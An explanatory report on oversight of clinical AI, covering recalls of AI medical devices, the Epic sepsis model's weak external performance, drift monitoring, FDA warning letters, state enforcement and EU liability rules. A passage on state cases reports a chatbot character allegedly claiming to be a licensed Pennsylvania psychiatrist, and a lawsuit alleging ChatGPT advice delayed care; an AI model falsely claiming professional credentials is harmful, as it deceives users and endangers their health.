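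About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Counting some devices more than once doesn't explain why so many recalls came early. An estimated 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2% had it within five years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because investors push for early launches. Another possible reason is that more hospitals use these products and notice their faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although they came from the FDA's public records.

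A follow-up study makes the link between clinical testing and fewer recalls look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

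Ren and colleagues examined whether the risk of recall was linked to having a clinical study, along with many other device characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% risk of recall in the first year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. In their abstract, they emphasise the higher risk for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the 95% interval for that hazard ratio ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Their statistical method shrinks uncertain effects, so the true link could be stronger than it appears.

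Recalls also reflect only faults that somebody noticed. Standalone software may have fewer recalls because it is safer, or because its errors are harder to see. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found neither a report in MAUDE nor a safety notice in any of 18 European countries. They matched records by name, so they may have missed some, but reports evidently don't give reliable warning of a recall.

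### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a predictive tool in use, that of Epic's sepsis model, came to light through a published study. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

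Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report the other results from Michigan in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, it would have missed about 1,700 of roughly 2,500 patients with sepsis and flagged about 6,100 patients without it.

Part of the gap may come from how Epic built and tested the model. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alarm after the order adds little. Epic also tested the model against a different definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for one model under three definitions.

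Michigan's result was in line with those from other hospitals. Patel and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.65 across 11 sites, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's deterioration index performed about as well in outside studies (0.79) as in Epic's own tests (0.80). Its end-of-life index scored 0.76 in outside studies and 0.89 in Epic's tests, but two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, who may be harder to tell apart by risk.

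In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that addressed some of the criticisms and that hospitals could tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
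| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alarms that were right, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site, and this time the results were consistent with the vendor's figures. But most alarms were still false, and staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the results don't show how well it works as supplied.

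The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable then. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there. However, no alarm could have given the excluded patients much warning.

In this rare case, outside scrutiny seems to have led to a better design. The scrutiny required researchers with access to tens of thousands of patient records, and they published their results three years after the model's release.

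### How a good model gets worse

A model can also work well at first and then perform worse as patients, equipment or practice change. This is called performance drift. Suppose the sepsis model catches 85% of cases in patients with normal immune systems, but only 40% in patients whose immune systems are too weak to produce a fever. The hospital then opens a cancer unit and sends some of its other patients elsewhere.

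| Sepsis cases caught | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal immune system | 306 of 360 | 204 of 240 |
| Weakened immune system | 16 of 40 | 64 of 160 |
| All patients | 322 of 400 (80.5%) | 268 of 400 (67%) |

The model works just as well as before for each kind of patient, but it misses 54 more cases a year. That is about one more a week across the whole hospital, which no single doctor is likely to notice.

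Babic and colleagues call this change in the mix of patients covariate shift. In concept drift, the same measurements come to mean something different. For example, if doctors start prescribing a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature becomes less reassuring than it was in the model's training data.

To detect drift, the hospital could take these steps:

1. Before launch, measure sensitivity, predictive value and calibration on its own patients, overall and for important groups.
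2. Store every prediction together with its inputs and the model's version.
3. Track the inputs each month, such as the share of patients with cancer or without a lactate result, since these can change before anyone knows the outcomes.
4. Each quarter, work out who had sepsis, including among patients the model did not flag, and recalculate the measures from step 1.
5. Investigate if a measure crosses a limit chosen in advance, and retune the model or switch it off if necessary.

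*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which a hospital would revalidate its model if the prevalence of the condition shifted by more than 10% or the AUC fell below 0.72. Each model needs its own limits, because a model that started with an AUC of 0.92 could get much worse before it reached 0.72.

The hospital in the table has about 100 sepsis cases a quarter. If sensitivity fell from 80.5% to 67%, the 95% confidence interval for one quarter would run from about 58% to 76%, so staff would probably notice the drop quickly. A hospital a tenth of the size would have only 40 cases in a year, with an interval from about 52% to 82%. Because that interval includes 80.5%, staff still couldn't be sure after a year of careful monitoring that sensitivity had changed.

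Successful treatment can distort monitoring as well as retraining. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 10 of those 30. The hospital then records 20 correct alarms instead of 30, and might switch off a model that is helping. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments "confounding medical interventions".

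An alarm can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alarm may prompt. A hospital could avoid both problems by running the model for a while without showing staff the alarms, but the four health systems relied on the alarms for patient care and could not turn them off.

### How many hospitals test their tools?

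Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. In a 2024 survey reported in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), 66% of hospitals using predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, and 53% had done so for bias. The same share, 53%, monitored most or all of their models after deployment.

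Testing for bias may therefore have become more common, though the two studies may not have counted it in the same way. Both rely on hospitals' descriptions of their own testing, so a hospital that ran one quick check before launch could report testing its model for accuracy, just as a hospital that recalculates its model's sensitivity every quarter could.

Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they had built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. For safety, hospitals that buy a model need to test it more, because they know less about it than hospitals that build their own. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural hospitals lack the technical infrastructure,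 dedicated staff, money and patient numbers to evaluate a model. Their patients may also differ most from those at the large hospitals where developers usually train models, so these hospitals most need local tests.

Hospitals are also adopting generative AI, which is harder to test. A hospital can use its records to calculate a sepsis alarm's sensitivity, but someone has to compare an AI-generated discharge summary with the patient's notes to check it. In the 2024 survey, 28% of the hospitals that did not routinely test or monitor their predictive models were already using generative AI in their records systems.

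Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, which they describe as more than double the 2024 rate. But the earlier survey counted only tools built into the records system. Use of those tools alone rose from 32% to 61%, which is still a fast increase.

### Who should do the monitoring?

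Manufacturers can see how their product performs at many sites, pool data from hospitals too small to detect drift alone, and fix the model. But they have a commercial reason not to look closely for failures. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of FDA-authorised AI models came with plans for surveillance after deployment. Babic and colleagues suggest requiring manufacturers to report every quarter on performance and on significant changes in training data or conditions of use. These reports would cover failures that appear only across many patients, provided that hospitals share those patients' outcomes.

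Hospitals hold that information and also know about local changes, such as a new cancer unit. The case for making them responsible for noticing failures is strong for a large teaching hospital but weak for a rural one with 40 sepsis cases a year.

An independent body with no product of its own to sell could combine data from many hospitals and compare competing products. Radiology has made a start with the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme, which monitors how imaging algorithms perform in real use, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched its voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, and the standards include monitoring safety performance, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

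The best arrangement would probably combine all three, with hospitals supplying outcomes, an independent registry analysing them and manufacturers fixing the problems. The registry would have to publish results for each hospital with enough cases, because an average across 50 hospitals could hide a model that fails badly at one of them.

Regulators are becoming more interested in monitoring. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. Its August 2026 discussion paper also addressed monitoring for generative AI, and Britain's national commission recommended continuous monitoring the following month. If regulators accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, as the FDA has suggested, poor monitoring will do more harm than it does now.

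Better monitoring will achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model.

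## Who enforces the rules, and how often?

Regulators, state officials and courts can all act against clinical AI that breaks the rules, but public cases are rare. By one count, the FDA had sent only three warning letters explicitly about AI device software by mid-2026, all of them about products it had never authorised. The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties, but its main duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028. Lawsuits by injured patients may provide some of the missing enforcement.

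| Rules | Who can act | Strongest power | Public action on clinical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting guidelines | Journals | Rejecting a paper | Few journals check compliance |
| US device law | FDA | Seizure, court injunctions and fines | A handful of warning letters |
| US nondiscrimination duty | Federal health department | Withdrawing federal money | Apparently none over decision tools |
| State consumer and licensing laws | Attorneys general and medical boards | Court orders and, under consumer law, fines | A settlement in Texas and several lawsuits |
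| EU device law | Notified bodies and national regulators | Withdrawing a certificate or banning sales | No published total |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | National authorities | Fines and bans | None possible for devices yet |

Enforcement by notified bodies is the hardest to judge. They can suspend or withdraw a certificate, which stops sales more reliably than a warning does, but nobody seems to publish how often they do this to AI products. Outsiders also don't see the products that fail their first assessment, because those never reach the market.

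### How the FDA's cases ended

In a warning letter, the FDA tells a company publicly that it appears to have broken the law. The company normally has 15 business days to explain how it will fix the problem. The letter carries no penalty, but the FDA can follow it with seizure, an injunction or fines.

Exer Labs received an FDA warning letter in February 2025. The company had treated its Exer Scan as equipment for measuring exercise, which needs no application to the agency. But its website advertised "Clinical AI" for diagnosing and treating muscle and joint disorders and for screening people with Parkinson's disease, according to FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218* (2025). The inspector also found no procedures for controlling the product's design, handling complaints or training staff. Exer Labs promised to have them in place by February 2025, and the FDA said it would inspect again.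 The agency does not appear to have published a closeout letter, its notice that a case is over, so the outcome isn't public.

The same is true of SeniorLife Technologies, which received a letter that August. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) reports that the company marketed its app as a way to "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease under the same exemption for exercise equipment.

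The case of WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, ended publicly. Its software estimates blood pressure from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. In July 2025 the FDA told the company that estimating blood pressure made the software a medical device, and rejected the argument that it was only a wellness feature. Bloomberg reported that WHOOP refused to switch the feature off (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025).

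In January 2026 the FDA changed its guidance to allow some blood pressure features as wellness products. WHOOP also changed its feature, including the dial that displays the readings, so that users would not think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically (MedTech Dive). In June the FDA closed the case, citing both the company's changes and the new guidance, and said it does not intend to enforce device rules on the modified feature (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2026). The FDA usually writes something different when it closes a case. For example, it told LifeVac that the company appeared to have addressed the violations (*LifeVac, LLC MARCS-CMS 713455*, 2026).

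It is therefore misleading to count WHOOP as a simple case of a company complying after a warning. The FDA may have been right to reconsider, since many people use such estimates only out of curiosity. But six months earlier it had told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was not low-risk, and someone with high blood pressure could still put off seeing a doctor because of a reassuring estimate. Other companies may also decide that they are better off continuing to sell while they wait for the FDA to reconsider.

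In May 2023 the FDA warned iRhythm, which makes a wearable heart monitor, partly because the company had changed its detection algorithm without submitting a new application. iRhythm then submitted two applications and received clearance in October 2024, about 17 months after the warning.

The most relevant letter of 2026 concerns patient-monitoring software that the FDA does not describe as AI. In October 2022, three months after clearance, Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions added a button for silencing alarms. The company had decided that the change needed no new application. The FDA disagreed because staff might miss a life-threatening condition (*Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 727803*, 2026). The agency inspected the company in February 2026, so hospitals could have used the button for more than three years before the FDA objected. A company that added a snooze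 button to the sepsis alarm from the earlier sections could face the same objection.

### What a handful of letters can show

The count of three comes from Innolitics' *A note too far* (2026), which used AI to classify the 3,612 warning letters in the FDA's online database. Of these, 263 concerned devices and 83 involved a device with software. The FDA had not yet sent any company a letter for retraining an authorised model without a new application. The count includes only letters that explicitly involve AI, so it could miss products that use machine learning if the FDA's letter didn't mention it.

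NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 letter as the FDA's fourth to mention AI. The FDA sent it to a maker of homeopathic drugs over the company's use of AI to comply with FDA rules, so it is not a case about clinical AI.

The absence of letters about retraining could mean that companies obey the rules or that the FDA rarely catches those that don't. Suppose that 5% of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices, or about 80, had undergone an unlawful change. If each had a 4% chance of leading to a letter, the chance of at least one letter would be

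$$1 - 0.96^{80} \approx 96\%$$

So if violations were that common, each one probably had less than a 4% chance of drawing a letter. If only five devices had been unlawfully changed, the absence of letters would be unsurprising even if the FDA caught a quarter of such changes on average. We can't tell from the record which case is closer to the truth.

Innolitics is more optimistic about changes to devices in general. It found 64 letters in which the FDA objected to a change or new use that a company had introduced without an application, and estimates that companies decide tens of thousands of times a year whether one is needed. It concludes that letting companies make these decisions works. But the FDA never examines most of them, as Innolitics points out, so the absence of an objection does not show that a decision was correct.

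The letters show that the FDA can easily find violations that are visible on a company's website. An official can see on Exer Labs' website that it is advertising a diagnosis it has no authorisation for, but could not learn from any website that a sepsis model misses far more cases in some ethnic groups.

### State cases

States can act against products that device law doesn't cover. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records and drafted notes in at least four hospitals in the state. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it might have broken the state's consumer protection law.

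Pieces denied any violation (Troutman Pepper, 2024). It agreed to explain its accuracy figures in its advertising or have an outside auditor substantiate them (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The agreement lasts five years and apparently included no fine. The company also objected that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. It argued that no industry-wide system existed for classifying such errors (quoted in Alder).

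That argument supports the settlement's main demand, because a buyer can't interpret an error rate without knowing what counts as a severe error. Even with a definition, such a low rate would be hard to prove. If the rate was per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. A hospital could have done that calculation before buying the software and asked how many summaries the company had checked.

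Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law instead. On 1 May 2026 its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which runs a platform where users talk to AI characters. One character allegedly told a state investigator that it was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and could assess whether medication might help (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The board wants a court order to stop such conduct. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) cites a provision under which the board does not have to show harm, so this law is faster to use than a claim for injury.

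McDermott's *Character flaw* describes this enforcement action as the first to accuse a chatbot of practising medicine without a licence. There appears to be no ruling yet. One open question is how far a company must police characters its users create. Law360 reports that courts have hardly begun to decide when a chatbot is a medical device or a wellness product.

A month after the lawsuit, a reporter still found characters on five other websites that claimed to have Pennsylvania medical licences and gave false licence numbers (White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). A month is a short time, and a court order might deter more companies than a complaint does. But companies could respond by preventing their chatbots from claiming licences, which would remove the false claims without improving the advice.

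Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, also under consumer protection law, but the federal health department has brought no known public case over providers' duty to look for discrimination in decision tools.

### Where enforcement runs out

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on wellness and decision support exempted some products from rules that the agency might previously have enforced against them. A fall in violations after that date would therefore be poor evidence that companies were behaving better. In Britain, much medical software needs no independent check, and proposals to give the regulator stronger powers are not yet law.

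Lack of staff is another possible reason for weak enforcement. The FDA cut jobs in April 2025, but the number of warning letters did not visibly fall. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) counts 59 letters about devices in 2025, up from 45 in 2024. Twelve of the 59 were about breast binders, and most of those were sent because manufacturers had not registered the products. Without those 12, the total was 47, about the same as the year before.

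Innolitics found three AI letters in the entire database, and the FDA sent four times as many about breast binders in a single quarter. The FDA evidently had enough staff to write more letters, so the small number about AI partly reflects its priorities and how easy each violation is to prove. Mondaq notes that the FDA moved quickly on WHOOP, sending its letter about two months after meeting the company. But evaluating a model takes different skills from writing letters about missing registrations, so the number of letters is weak evidence of whether the FDA has enough people who can evaluate models.

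In the EU, notified bodies both assess new products and supervise those already certified. Their limited capacity was one reason the EU extended the deadlines for moving older devices to the current device law. The AI Act will add to their work and require new expertise. A notified body with a long queue of new products will find it hard to spend more time supervising those it has already certified.

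EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and many missed that deadline. These authorities also need staff who understand both machine learning and medicine, and device companies can usually pay such people more.

### Fines that cannot yet apply

The AI Act caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. Each country sets its own detailed rules on penalties and can also use warnings.

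| Company's worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €4 million, a small company | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| €100 million, a large company | €3 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion, a large company | €60 million | €60 million |

Collecting records from patients missing from its data might well cost a small company more than the €120,000 fine, so the fine alone may not persuade it to collect them. Losing the right to sell the product would be a much greater threat. Hospitals can be fined too, but each country decides whether to fine public bodies, so a public hospital that trained nobody to respond to its sepsis alarm might pay nothing.

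No authority can yet fine a device maker for breaching these duties, because they do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Even then, many models already on sale will be exempt, and the proposed reform of device law could remove most of the duties before that date. The Act's ban on certain uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation, already applies to everyone and carries higher fines, but ordinary diagnostic software is unlikely to break it. Until 2028, authorities must rely mainly on device law, whose penalties each country sets.

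### Can patients' lawsuits do the job instead?

A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them even if no regulator is watching. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation. Member countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that go on the market after that date. They explicitly treat software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

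Patients rarely have access to a model's data or code, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is probably right. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

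Delaying the AI Act therefore also weakens liability. If the Act's rules on training data applied now, a patient could try to use a breach of them as an easier way to prove a defect. Until August 2028, patients have to find a breach of device law or argue that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Causation would still be difficult to prove. In the earlier example, the sepsis model missed 40 of 100 cases outside the largest ethnic group, and a fairer one would have missed only 15. A patient whose case was missed could argue that a fairer model would probably have caught it, with a chance of 25 in 40, or 63%. But if earlier treatment would have prevented the injury in only half of such patients, the chance that a fairer model would have spared this patient falls to 31%. That is too low for a court that requires proof that the claim is more likely true than not, although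 some courts award partial damages for a lost chance of recovery. The patient would also have to find out that the gap existed, which is much easier if the company has published results for each group.

In the United States, whether a device's maker can be sued under state law depends partly on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. It had held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block such claims, because that review is mainly about equivalence rather than safety. Most authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route, so their makers usually can't use FDA clearance to block a claim.

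But patients face other obstacles. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. Many courts also hold that a company has met its duty to warn if it warned the doctor, even if the patient never heard of the risk.

Courts judge doctors by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes a risk of liability both for following wrong AI advice and for failing to use an accurate tool. The first risk is more immediate because a doctor who follows an obviously wrong recommendation can already be negligent. The second requires showing that careful doctors would normally use the tool, which is difficult while hospitals differ so much in which tools they have installed.

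Aiersilan suggests treating the doctor and the AI as one responsible unit. This reflects how they work together, but software can't pay damages, so a court would still have to divide liability among the doctor, the hospital and the company. Health care providers want companies to bear more of it. In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is good when a model fails in a way no doctor could detect, but poor when a hospital ignores the instructions or assigns nobody to respond to alarms.

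People have also begun suing the makers of general chatbots. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led to a delay in seeking care and then a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Such lawsuits can cover products that device regulators don't oversee, but they usually take years and start only after someone is hurt. They also do little about small harms spread over many patients, since patients are unlikely to sue over a slightly lower chance of an early diagnosis.

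### The case for restraint

Regulators can argue that they should be judged by whether products are safe, not by how many punishments they issue. A company that fixes its software in a month protects patients better than one that fights a fine for three years. Companies may also report problems more readily if they don't expect punishment for every mistake. Innolitics notes that the FDA settles many disputes after an inspection without sending a warning letter, so a count of warning letters leaves out these successes.

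Recalls support this argument. Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled AI devices, far more than have drawn warning letters. iRhythm's case also shows that a warning letter can lead a company to submit its changes for review, even without a fine.

But quiet correction works only if somebody notices the problem and the company then acts. The FDA did not notice Nihon Kohden's change for more than three years, and WHOOP kept its feature running until the policy changed. Quiet correction also works best when companies believe that refusing will bring something worse. The FDA can take stronger action, but no public AI case shows it going beyond a letter, so companies have had little reason to fear it.

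The FDA could test the argument by inspecting randomly chosen AI device makers, instead of mainly those that have attracted attention. If it inspected 150 and found no serious violations, the true share of violators would very probably be below 2%, and the agency's restraint would look justified. If it found 20 violators, the small number of warning letters would look much more like a failure to check.
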